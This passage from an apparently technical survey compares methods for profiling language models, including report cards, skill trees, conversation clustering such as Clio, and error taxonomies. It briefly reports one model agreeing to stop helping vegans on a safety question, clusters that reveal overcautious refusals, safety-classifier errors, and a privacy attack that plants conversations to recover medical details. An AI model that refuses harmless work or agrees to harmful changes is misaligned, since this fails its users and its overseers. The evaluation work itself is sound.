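In the main experiments, the describer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used 40 questions to write each card, which was limited to 768 words and 12 subtopics.

Suppose the model answers both questions about forces correctly in the first quiz but gets a question about action-reaction pairs wrong in a later one. The first summary lists its grasp of Newton's laws as a strength, and the later summary lists the mistake. The merged entry keeps both, as Llama's physics card does.

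The researchers also tried giving the describer all the questions and answers at once, but the resulting cards were often too general and missed finer points. A describer given 40 answers probably summarizes what most of them share, so it can easily mention mechanics in general and omit a single mistake about action-reaction pairs. With only eight answers, the mistake is more likely to enter the summary, and the merging step can then preserve it. PRESS did better than the one-pass method on most of the four topics tested. Later rounds also helped, though sometimes only slightly. Between the first and fifth rounds, a second model's accuracy at matching cards to answers rose from 64% to 69% in physics, but only from 72% to 73% in math.

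Each detail rests on little evidence, however. If each question counts toward only one entry, 40 questions leave about four for each of ten entries. A model that answers 80% of electromagnetism questions correctly has an 18% chance of missing at least two out of four, which its card might report as a weakness. The describer's instructions also require "judgmental phrasing" and forbid references to specific problems, so a reader can't tell whether "significant errors" means two mistakes or ten.

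### Matching cards to completed quizzes

The first test, *contrastive accuracy*, measures whether a card is specific enough to identify its model. A language model called the guesser receives two models' cards and both models' answers to three new questions, then matches each card to a set of answers. Random guessing would be right half the time. Yang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B as the guesser and tested every pairing of nine models, with 8,640 trials per topic.

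They compared the cards with two baselines. In the *few-shot* baseline, the guesser gets up to four sample answers from each model instead of a card. The *constant predictor* assigns the higher-scoring quiz to whichever model scored higher on the whole dataset, without using cards or samples. If the quizzes are tied, it picks at random.

| Topic | Report cards | Few-shot examples | Constant predictor |
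|---|---|---|---|
| High school math | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High school chemistry | 71% | 59% | 70% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| High school world history | 62% | 61% | 61% |
| Machine learning | 66% | 63% | 65% |
| College math | 71% | 64% | 68% |
| Safety: consenting to harmful changes | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Safety: preferring immediate rewards | 80% | 95% | 60% |
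| Chinese grammar | 78% | 82% | not available |

On the seven academic topics, the cards beat the constant predictor by less than two percentage points on average, so much of their success could come from showing which model is stronger. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly, another answers 60%, and their mistakes are independent. Guessing that the stronger model produced the better of two three-question quizzes would then be right about 70% of the time, close to the results for physics and chemistry.

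The guesser's task was harder than the constant predictor's, because the guesser had neither the models' overall scores nor the correct answers. It may also have used more specific clues in the cards. But its accuracy was higher for pairs of models with a larger gap in ability, as it would be if the guesser relied partly on ability. A stricter test would use models with equal scores, or only questions that both models had answered correctly, as VibeCheck's math comparison did.

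Contrastive accuracy also depends on the guesser. In a smaller experiment with physics cards, accuracy was 78% with Llama-3.1-405B, 68% with Llama-3-70B and 44% with Llama-3-8B, which is below the 50% expected by chance. A low score can therefore mean that the guesser is weak rather than that the card is vague. Llama-3-70B was also right more often when physics cards had separate entries (72%) than when they were single paragraphs (64%).

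### Removing the models' style

On the safety questions, the cards were 18 and 20 points ahead of the constant predictor, so they conveyed much more than which model scored higher. But the few-shot examples did even better. Many models used stock phrases in these answers, such as "As an AI language model". A guesser can match these phrases between the samples and the quiz without learning anything about the model's choices. The cards were meant to leave out such habits of wording.

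Yang and colleagues therefore removed the style from the quiz answers and ran the test again. For the academic questions, they told GPT-4 Turbo to paraphrase each answer, keeping its meaning but hiding which model wrote it. Paraphrasing did not disguise the safety answers well enough, so they deleted everything except the final choice. For example, when one question asked Llama-3-8B to stop helping people who mention being vegan, the model expressed hesitation and then agreed at length, and the edited answer was "(A)". With style removed, the cards gave the highest accuracy, and accuracy fell much more with few-shot examples than with the cards.

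This is good evidence that the cards depend less on wording than sample answers do. But reducing an answer to one letter also removes the model's reasons and hesitation, which are part of its behavior. Paraphrasing may remove too little, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could still recognize models from paraphrased responses.

### Ranking models by their cards

A card can identify a model and still give a false impression of its ability. The second test therefore compares two rankings of the same models, one based on their answers and one based on their cards. Both use Elo, a rating system from chess in which the winner of each match gains points and the loser loses them. A win earns more points against a higher-rated opponent.

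new rating = old rating + 32 × (result − expected result)

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Every model starts at 1200, so the expected result of the first match is 0.5 and the winner rises to 1216. A model rated 1200 has an expected result of 0.24 against one rated 1400, so it gains 24 points if it wins.

For *ground-truth Elo* on the academic questions, a model wins a match when it answers a question correctly and its opponent does not. On Chinese grammar, the model whose answer GPT-4o-mini prefers wins. For *card Elo*, GPT-4o-mini reads two cards, with the models renamed Bob and Claire, and decides which is the better student. The researchers then calculate R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that a straight-line fit to the other explains. An R² of 1 means that the ratings correspond perfectly.

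On both the academic topics and Chinese grammar, card Elo had a higher R² than the models' general Chatbot Arena ratings or ratings based on GPT-4o-mini's comparisons of sample answers. The sample-based ratings still had a lower R² than card Elo when the researchers averaged them over ten sets of samples. Card Elo used only two comparisons per pair of models on each academic topic, while ground-truth Elo used 120.

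This test checks only whether a card gives the right overall impression of ability, though Yang and colleagues call it a measure of faithfulness. If a card's entries on mechanics and optics were swapped, the judge could still choose the right student. The describer was also given the reference answers, so it could work out roughly how many of the 40 questions the model had got right. The academic ranking covered 17 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, and even vague cards could put many of them in the right order.

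The details of a card are sometimes right too. According to Llama-3-8B's math card, the model "struggles with combinatorial concepts". On a new question about how many ways there are to pick three playing cards of different suits, the model answered 1,716 instead of 8,788. But the researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such statements are right.

### What people thought of the cards

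In the third test, 18 volunteers gave 230 ratings. They saw a question, a model's answer and the relevant part of the model's card, and rated that part from 1 to 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity. The average score for each was above 4. Cards on safety topics scored higher than academic ones for relevance and informativeness, perhaps because academic questions are more varied.

These ratings suggest that people find the cards readable, but they are weak evidence of accuracy. None of the three scales measured whether a statement was true, though volunteers could compare it with one answer. The high relevance ratings are unsurprising because a language model had selected the excerpts to fit each question and answer. GPT-4o wrote the cards for this test, including the one about itself, so the ratings may not apply to the cards that Claude wrote for the other tests.

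The researchers hoped that a language model could replace the volunteers, but Llama-3.1-70B agreed with them only weakly to moderately. On a scale where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relationship, the correlation was 0.27 for relevance, 0.31 for informativeness and 0.04 for clarity. Adding three examples of human ratings raised the first two to 0.34 and 0.39, but the correlation for clarity fell to zero, even though the model's clarity ratings were only about half a point from the human ones on average. People probably found nearly every excerpt clear, so their ratings varied too little to show a correlation.

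### Finding weaknesses from scores

PRESS relies on the describer to judge which weaknesses are serious. Other methods calculate this from benchmark scores. QualEval (Murahari et al., 2024) has a language model derive a fixed number of skills, such as 20, from a benchmark's questions. An optimization program assigns each question to some of these skills, and the skills with the lowest scores are the model's weaknesses. But the skills in a fixed list can be too broad to locate a problem or too narrow to give an overview.

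*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges skills in a tree and uses it to produce a *weakness profile*, a list of skills on which the model performs poorly. A language model first describes the skill that each question requires. EvalTree then groups the questions by running k-means on the embeddings of these descriptions, and splits each group again until every branch ends in a single question. A language model then names each group based on the names of the groups within it. On a math benchmark, for instance, EvalTree found that GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyze geometric relationships.

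To find weaknesses, the software starts at the top of the tree and tests whether the model's accuracy on each group of questions is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. With a threshold of 60% and a 5% significance level, accuracy is significantly low if the model gets at most 7 of 20 questions right, or at most 51 of 100. The software reports a group only if accuracy is also significantly low on all its sufficiently large subgroups. If a model is poor at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, the software therefore looks further down the tree and may report only abstract algebra. It does not correct for running many tests, so a large tree can produce some false weaknesses.

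Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with QualEval and with TextDiff, which they adapted from Zhong and colleagues' 2022 method. In TextDiff, a describer sees some questions the model failed and some it answered correctly, and suggests what might make the failed ones hard. On new questions, models scored lower in the areas EvalTree had listed as weaknesses than in those the other methods had listed. Zeng and colleagues also simulated the scores of a model with ten known weaknesses, and EvalTree generally recovered these best. Listing 20 weaknesses cost about 8 times as much with QualEval as with EvalTree, and about 20 times as much with TextDiff.

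The profiles were also useful for training. The researchers generated new math problems aimed at the weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B and trained the model on them. Its accuracy rose 2.5 times as much as it did with the same number of problems written for general math ability.

EvalTree builds its tree from the questions, so its profile, unlike a report card, doesn't describe the model's answers. It can identify trigonometry as a weakness but can't explain what the model does wrong. A low score may even reflect a problem with the scoring. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked below the much weaker Alpaca 13B in a group of prompts that EvalTree had named "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts". Many of these prompts asked for toxic content, and voters tended to prefer models that supplied it, so a reader who saw only the group's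 name would draw the wrong conclusion about GPT-4.

### More specific profiles

*COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) mainly aims to avoid overly broad names. It pairs the most similar prompts in a benchmark and has a language model write the most specific request that both contain. It then pairs these requests in the same way until only one remains. For example, one prompt was a request for a neural network that computes a logical function, and another was for a longer version of a research abstract on detecting intrusions. Their shared request was for a detailed technical document explaining how neural networks are structured. On real user requests, these descriptions averaged 22 words, compared with 6 for EvalTree's names, and preserved about twice as much of the important information in the original prompts.

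It is less clear that the longer descriptions lead to better reports. Balakrishnan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini write a report of about 1,000 words on a model's results for 64 prompts, then estimate the score for each prompt from the report. The correlation between estimated and real scores was 0.45 with COMPREHEND and 0.36 with EvalTree for Llama-2 7B, and 0.20 and 0.19 for Gemma 7B. With so few prompts, these differences could be due to chance. The report had also summarized results for these same prompts, so the test measures how much information the report preserved rather than how well it predicts new results.

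A finer profile also needs more questions, because each skill must have enough of them. *SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) generated new questions until every label in its taxonomy had at least 19. It found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models were strong at coding overall, especially in JavaScript, but lagged behind in C and Java. Even 19 questions may be too few to detect small differences. If each answer were marked right or wrong, a score of 50% on 19 questions would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

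Some profiles are designed to help choose a model for each task. *SkillEval* (2026) uses numerical skill profiles of 3,811 models to estimate which one is most likely to answer a given question correctly. In *Trust by Design*, Okamoto, Erol and Matlin (2026) propose having a language model list the skills that each answer shows or lacks, then choosing the best model within a budget. This would give the user reasons for the choice, but they have not yet tested the proposal.

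### Letting a model write the questions

All of these profiles are limited by the questions used to produce them. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) criticizes report cards and VibeCheck for summarizing a single fixed set of outputs, which makes it easy to mistake quirks of that set for general behavior. The paper adds that a general-knowledge benchmark covers only a small fraction of facts. In its own method, a language model guesses where the subject model will fail and writes new questions to test the guess. But the method keeps only the questions that the subject model gets wrong, so it can't show how common the failures are.

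*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) looks for successes as well as failures. A "scientist" model invents tasks, discards those too similar to earlier ones, tests the subject model and writes a "Capability Report". With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 attempts produced 1,330 distinct tasks. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did the first two and left "Dog" in place.

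People judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid, and their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers largely matched the automatic scores. Those scores were slightly too high, though, and matched people's verdicts less closely on very difficult tasks. The report highlights surprising results, so it doesn't give a balanced picture of ordinary performance. Lu and colleagues recommend using the report alongside existing tests, with some human review.

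The choice of scientist also affects the report. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it generated 2,873 distinct tasks, many of them more abstract, on subjects such as quantum-inspired biology and languages for imaginary species. It also uncovered different failures, such as GPT-4o using animal names when asked to build a cipher from color names.

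## Grouping a large collection of conversations and naming the groups

A company that runs a chatbot may have millions of conversations and little idea what they contain. To find uses it wouldn't know to write test questions about, it can sort the conversations into a taxonomy and count how many belong to each category. The two main methods are to cluster the conversations and then have a describer name the clusters, or to have a describer write the categories and then classify every conversation.

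### Clustering first

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with Claude, mostly without having staff read them. It works in five steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a question about each conversation in at most two sentences. One such question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The researchers call each attribute they extract a *facet*. Software computes simple facets, such as the number of turns, directly.
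2. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers.
3. K-means groups similar answers, sometimes into many thousands of clusters.
4. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random answers from each cluster and the 50 nearest answers outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words.
5. The same model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy.

The answers from outside the cluster help the describer choose a specific name. Without them, it might call several neighboring clusters "Help with programming".

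In the fifth step, a list of thousands of clusters may be too long for the model to read at once. The software therefore embeds the names and descriptions and divides the clusters into neighborhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to a category and renames the categories to fit their contents. Each level is smaller than the one below it by the same factor:

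factor = (top categories / base clusters)^(1 / (levels − 1))

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor between levels is 0.01^(1/2), or 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 categories. The researchers estimate that processing 100,000 conversations with a hierarchy of this size costs $48.81, including $45 for the first step.

Clio has four privacy safeguards. It instructs models to omit private details when they summarize conversations and again when they describe clusters. It also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

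Clusters can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. Each request was harmless, but Anthropic investigated and found a coordinated spam operation.

### How well the clusters match known topics

When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries against the conversations, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the topics. They also reviewed 183 clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

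To test the whole Clio system, researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages from 20 known categories, such as financial planning. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy was at least 92% in every language. On a second set of conversations, about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%.

These figures show that Clio's small clusters rarely mix topics, but not that Clio can find the right categories itself, because the researchers gave it the 20 known categories to match clusters to. The test conversations were also written to fit a category, so they are probably tidier than real ones. When Clio generated its own top-level categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

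### Writing the categories first

Wan, Safavi and colleagues (2024), in *TnT-LLM*, reverse the order. They studied conversations from 2023 with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat-based search engine. The user of their method states a purpose, such as finding out what people intend to do, and the desired number of categories. The method then works as follows:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation in about 20 words, with the purpose in mind.
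2. The describer reads a batch of 200 summaries and writes a first set of categories, each with a name and description.
3. For each further batch of 200, the describer checks how well the categories fit, lists problems and revises the set.
4. A final prompt has the describer check the quality and format of the result.
5. GPT-4 assigns categories to a larger sample of conversations. A cheap classifier learns from these labels and sorts the rest.

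The categories can vary from run to run, so the researchers ran the procedure ten times and kept the version that did best on separate conversations.

The TnT-LLM paper compares its method with k-means clusters named by GPT-4. Three of the researchers rated the categories assigned to 200 conversations without knowing which method had produced them. The cluster names described subjects accurately but often failed to capture what users intended. TnT-LLM with GPT-4 did best in most comparisons. But the accuracy test was lenient, because raters only had to prefer the assigned category to a random one from the same taxonomy. If two of ten categories were nearly identical, a conversation assigned to one would be tested against the other only one time in nine.

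The lightweight classifier did about as well as GPT-4. On 400 conversations that people had labeled, it chose the same main intent as the human majority 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.5% for GPT-4. Both disagreed with the human majority on about a third of the conversations, so a category's share of the total is only a rough estimate. People found the task hard too, with an average kappa of 0.56 between pairs of labelers.

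*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) shows the describer one document at a time, along with the list of topics so far. The describer either chooses a topic from the list or adds a new one. Afterward, a language model merges near-duplicates and the software removes rare topics. When the model later assigns topics to documents, it must quote a passage that supports each choice, so a reader can check it. On Wikipedia articles, the groups scored 0.74 for how well they matched human categories, where 1 is a perfect match. An older statistical method that describes topics as lists of words scored 0.64. On summaries of US bills, the gap was smaller (0.57 against 0.52).

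GoalEx, the method in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (2023), describes each cluster with a statement that is true or false of any text, such as "has a positive sentiment". The user supplies a goal and the number of clusters. A language model proposes candidate statements and checks every text against every candidate. An optimization program then selects a set of statements that covers the texts with little overlap. With 50 candidates and 10,000 texts, the model makes 500,000 checks. TopicGPT needs only 10,000 because it gives the model all the topics at once for each text.

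### Eight conversations, grouped both ways

Suppose a collection contains these eight conversations.

| | Request | Subject | Kind of help | Assistant's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix a bug in a Python script | Python | Fix | Asks for details |
| 2 | Explain a Python loop | Python | Explain | Answers at once |
| 3 | Write a Python script to rename files | Python | Write | Answers at once |
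| 4 | Explain why bread needs salt | Bread | Explain | Answers at once |
| 5 | Write a recipe for rye bread | Bread | Write | Asks for details |
| 6 | Rescue dough that won't rise | Bread | Fix | Asks for details |
| 7 | Explain how rental deposits work | Renting | Explain | Suggests a lawyer |
| 8 | Write a letter to a landlord | Renting | Write | Suggests a lawyer |

If software embeds one-sentence summaries of these requests and runs k-means with three clusters, it will probably group them by subject, because "Python" and "bread" affect the embeddings more than "fix" and "explain". The describer then names the clusters "Python programming", "Baking bread" and "Renting a home".

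Now suppose a describer writes the categories first and is told to sort requests by the kind of help users want. From the first four conversations, it proposes "Fix code", "Explain something" and "Write code". The next four include requests for a recipe, a letter and help with dough that won't rise, so it broadens two of the categories to "Fix a problem" and "Write something". The model then classifies all eight conversations, putting 1 and 6 in "Fix a problem", 2, 4 and 7 in "Explain something", and 3, 5 and 8 in "Write something".

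No two conversations are together in both results. A common measure of how well two groupings agree is the *adjusted Rand index* (ARI), which counts pairs of texts and corrects for chance:

ARI = (pairs together in both − pairs expected by chance) / (average number of pairs together in each − pairs expected by chance)

Each grouping puts 7 of the 28 possible pairs together, so chance would produce 7 × 7 / 28, or 1.75 shared pairs. The two groupings share none, so the ARI is (0 − 1.75) / (7 − 1.75), or −0.33. An ARI of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. These two groupings therefore agree less than chance would predict, although both are accurate.

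Most of the difference arises because only the second describer was given the purpose. Clustering could also group the requests by kind of help if the question in Clio's first step were "What kind of help does the user want, leaving out the subject?" The summaries of conversations 1 and 6 would then be almost the same. Jiang and colleagues did something similar by keeping only the relevant sparse autoencoder features. Writing the categories first makes this kind of grouping easier, because the describer still has the purpose when it forms the groups.

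A language model can also choose the questions. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) have a model pick several aspects of a set of papers, such as research problem and method, and summarize each paper once per aspect. Software clusters the summaries for each aspect separately, then selects the combination of clusters that fits the papers best. They compared the results with taxonomies that experts wrote for survey articles. Their method had an ARI of 0.19, while GoalEx had 0.09 and TnT-LLM had 0.02. Even 0.19 is low, perhaps because experts can divide a field in many reasonable ways.

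### Number of groups, depth, overlap and leftovers

Conversations rarely fall into an obvious number of groups. Tamkin and colleagues found that they vary continuously, with no clear boundaries between types. The researchers adjust the number of clusters, k, to the size of the collection but keep it secret, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. Many small clusters preserve detail, but several may cover the same activity, so the size of one cluster can understate how common that activity is.

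A hierarchy lets readers choose the level of detail, but building one requires deciding where to subdivide. *TaxoAdapt* (Kargupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases this on the number of papers in each category. With a threshold of 40, for example, it would divide a category that has 100 papers and no subcategories. If a category already has subcategories but 50 of its papers fit none of them, it would add new subcategories beside the old ones. A paper can belong to more than one category.

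Letting a conversation belong to several categories preserves information about its different purposes, but language models may assign too many. When Wan and colleagues let GPT-4 assign every intent that applied, it chose more than people did and matched their set exactly in only 32% of cases, or 11% for subjects. With one category per conversation, the shares add up to 100%, but any secondary purpose goes unrecorded. Microsoft's *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) classifies one randomly chosen prompt from each conversation with its workplace assistant, M365 Copilot Chat, and supplies three other prompts as context. If a user asks for a summary and then a translation, only one of these requests receives a label.

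GoalEx instead tries to put each text in exactly one cluster. Pham and colleagues point out that this can remove topics that often occur together but differ in meaning. For example, if most users who ask for code also ask for an explanation of it, GoalEx may keep only one of the two topics.

Texts that fit no category are also a problem. K-means assigns every text to a cluster, so an odd conversation goes into the nearest one even if it fits poorly. TnT-LLM has an "Other" category, but used it for fewer than 0.5% of conversations. That rate may be low simply because the ten intent categories were broad enough to fit almost anything.

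Rare behaviors can also disappear when a method removes small groups. For the US bills, Pham and colleagues built their topics from 1,000 summaries and removed any topic that came up fewer than 10 times. A topic in 0.5% of the summaries would come up about five times, so it would usually be removed. Tamkin and colleagues likewise warn that Clio can't detect extreme misuse that occurs only once.

### When a good name hides a mixed group

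If k-means split the eight conversations into two clusters, it might put the bread and renting conversations together. A describer could call this cluster "Everyday household questions", which fits all five conversations but leaves out that two are about tenancy law. The describer's task is to find a name that fits, so a fluent name is weak evidence that the conversations belong together.

Sampling adds to the problem. If 2% of a large cluster is about a different subject, the 50 summaries given to Clio's describer will include no example of it 36% of the time (0.98^50). When they include one, the name will probably still reflect the other 49.

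In *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs*, Brady and Islam (2025) show the describer even less text. They took 8,047 political advertisements from October 2024, removed near-duplicates, and clustered the rest with HDBSCAN, which placed 4,510 advertisements in 73 clusters and left many others out. A small Llama model then went through the clusters one at a time, reading five advertisements from each and adding a new topic if no existing one fitted. In a second pass, it assigned every cluster to a topic from the finished list.

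The method produced 15 topics, some with misleading names. One example under "personal freedom" says only that a candidate "will always fight for Montana Values in the Senate". The list also contains both "voting rights" and "voting", and the method has no step for merging them. The order in which the model processes the clusters may also affect the topics, since it compares each cluster only with topics it has already created.

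In one test, two people chose the best of three labels for each of ten advertisements. They preferred the new method's label 12 times out of 20, compared with 5 for labels that the same model had written for each cluster separately. But the average ratings were almost the same, at 2.8 and 2.7 on a five-point scale. Sharing one list across clusters makes the labels more consistent, but this test is too small to show that it makes them more accurate.

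### Letting agents revise the taxonomy

Testing a category on new texts can reveal that it is misleading. *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) includes this test in a system of several agents. Six or seven proposers read different samples and draft categories, and a synthesizer merges the drafts. An auditor then tries to place unseen texts in the categories and rates its confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. If a category's average confidence is below 3, an investigator can look up relevant texts and recommend splitting, merging or renaming it. A critic checks the whole taxonomy for gaps and overlaps, and a coordinating model decides which agent to use next and when to stop.

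Löwe and Silcock tested the system on seven collections that people had already sorted. The agents' average ARI was 47% higher than that of the best earlier method when every method that needed the true number of groups was given it. Two of the tests used the same 2,974 requests to a voice assistant, sorted into 60 intents in one test and 18 broader domains in the other.

| Method | Groups by intent | ARI | Groups by domain | ARI |
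|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model embeddings with k-means | 60 (given) | 0.40 | 18 (given) | 0.49 |
| TopicGPT | 15 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.18 |
| Agents, without a target number | 57 | 0.70 | 16 | 0.59 |

TopicGPT received the same prompt for both tasks, so the prompt could not indicate which grouping the researchers wanted. The agents could receive a description of the intended grouping, which gave them an advantage. Removing the description lowered their ARI by an average of 0.05 across the seven collections.

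Removing the auditor, investigator and critic lowered the average ARI by only 0.01, so most of the benefit apparently came from merging several independent drafts rather than from repeated checking. Checking helped more when the first drafts were worse. When the researchers halved each proposer's sample, the later agents corrected about seven times as much error in the number of groups.

The agents also came closer to the right level of detail when they were given a target range for the number of groups. On forum titles from 121 sites, they formed only 35 groups without a target, with an ARI of 0.18. With a target range around the true number, the ARI rose to 0.46. On Reddit comments sorted by emotion, no method exceeded an ARI of 0.08. At standard prices, building taxonomies for all seven collections without a target number would cost about $265, compared with $31 for TopicGPT. Löwe and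 Silcock left TnT-LLM out of the comparison because its code is not public.

### What users ask and how the model behaves

A taxonomy of requests describes the users more than the model. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on two public collections of conversations with other chatbots. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test a model's limits. These differences come from who used each service and why.

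To group conversations by the model's behavior, the question used in the first step must be about the assistant. In the table of eight conversations, the question "How did the assistant respond?" would put 1, 5 and 6 together, because the assistant asked for details in each. This third grouping differs from the groupings by subject and by kind of help.

Asking both questions together is often more useful than asking either one alone. Clio's users can group conversations by request and then color each cluster by how often Claude refused. A cluster of harmless requests with many refusals would suggest Claude is too cautious. Grouping by behavior alone could hide this, because justified and unjustified refusals might form one large cluster.

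Tamkin and colleagues used the same approach to find mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. In clusters where they differed, the classifiers often wrongly flagged résumé advice and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This analysis treats Claude's ratings as correct, but they had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings in a separate check of 200 conversations, so some of the apparent mistakes may be Claude's own.

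This method works only for behaviors that someone has thought to measure, such as refusals. An open question about the assistant's response can reveal other behaviors, but the summary it produces must leave out the conversation's topic. Otherwise "asked for the error message" and "asked about the flour" may end up in different clusters, although the assistant asked for information in both cases.

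### Private details in cluster summaries

A summary of many conversations can still reveal something about one person, especially if it quotes them. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When summaries quoted example conversations, planted text appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and removed text that looked like personal details, and no planted text appeared in the summaries. These steps also reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The text filter was designed to recognize text like the planted examples, so it might miss other identifying details, such as a description of someone's job and town.

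Deliberate attacks are harder to prevent. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations. The simulated attacker could add conversations to the collection and already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker could recover the target's medical history from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases, though less often in large collections. Automated privacy checks missed major leaks.

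In August 2026, Anthropic announced a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude's usage with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published summaries from it. Anthropic reported that outside testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider people outside Anthropic who add conversations in order to extract private details, and that the pilot gives them more opportunity and more reason to try.

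## Sorting a model's errors into named types

A taxonomy can also cover a model's mistakes, but one wrong answer often has several possible explanations. One benchmark problem was to find all positive integers a, b and c whose cubes add up to 2001. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite found that 10, 10 and 1 work and wrote out all three orders in its reasoning, but its final answer gave only one of them. It also skipped the case where the largest number is 9, which has no solutions. The model may have misread the question as asking for a single example, failed to copy the other two solutions, or ended its search too early.

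This question is about number theory, so a skill profile such as EvalTree's would count the failure against that topic. But the model had found every solution, so more training on number theory might not help. To identify the mistake, someone has to read the model's answer as well as the question.

### Diagnosing and sorting the errors

ErrorMap, the method in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, has a language model do this reading. It works as follows:

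1. The describer reads a question, a model's wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting evidence. It then identifies the first major error and gives it a short label in its own words, such as "Incomplete solution set".
2. The describer turns the labels into a list of named and defined error types, working through batches of up to 500 labels as in TnT-LLM.
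3. A language model assigns every label to the type that fits it best.
4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 within each type to create subtypes, up to three levels deep.

The instructions call for error types that name a skill rather than a subject, so the same types can apply to medicine, law and programming. For example, they allow "Factual Error" but not "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge".

Correct answers from other models are useful when a benchmark supplies only a final number or letter. They may also help when the describer would have made the same mistake, which is a realistic risk. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both answered wrongly on one leaderboard dataset, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

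In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Yin, Sun and colleagues collected errors from 15 models and argue that predefined categories can't capture the full range of mistakes.

The subtypes are less reliable than the top level. One subtype of "Inappropriate Refusal" is "Failure to Refuse Disallowed", which is the opposite mistake. "Answer-Choice Mapping Failure" is two levels below "Missing Required Element", even though a separate type covers choosing the wrong answer option.

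### Counting only the first error

ErrorMap records only the first major error because later mistakes often follow from it. If a model calculates 7 × 8 as 54 and uses the result in five more steps, all five results may be wrong, but there is only one mistake to fix.

An early error isn't always the one that affects the answer, though. In the problem about cubes, skipping the 9 didn't change the answer, but leaving out two solutions did. A model can also correct an error before it affects later steps, so *Reasoning Jury* (2026) has a separate type for such errors.

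Counting only the first error can also hide later ones. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a programming language released in 2024, and categorized each failed program by the first failure they observed. More than four-fifths of the failed programs contained syntax from other languages, which Cangjie's compiler rejects. A program that doesn't compile never runs, so any mistakes in its logic remain hidden. When agents could run the compiler and revise their code, more of the failed programs compiled. Among programs translated from Python, only the agents' failures included a noticeable share of logic errors. A developer comparing the two sets of results might conclude that agents reason worse, when the agents had only fixed the errors that came first.

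### What ErrorAtlas contains

ErrorAtlas is a taxonomy that the same researchers built by applying ErrorMap to 83 models on 35 datasets, which cover general knowledge, math, medicine, tables, code and software tool use. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, 7,049 in total. The describer, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, sorted these failures into 17 types. The table shows eight of them, with separate figures for three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning.

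| Error type | All 35 datasets | MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 7.6% |
| Misinterpreting the task | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 34.5% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| Factual error | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| Counting error | 4.7% | 5.4% |

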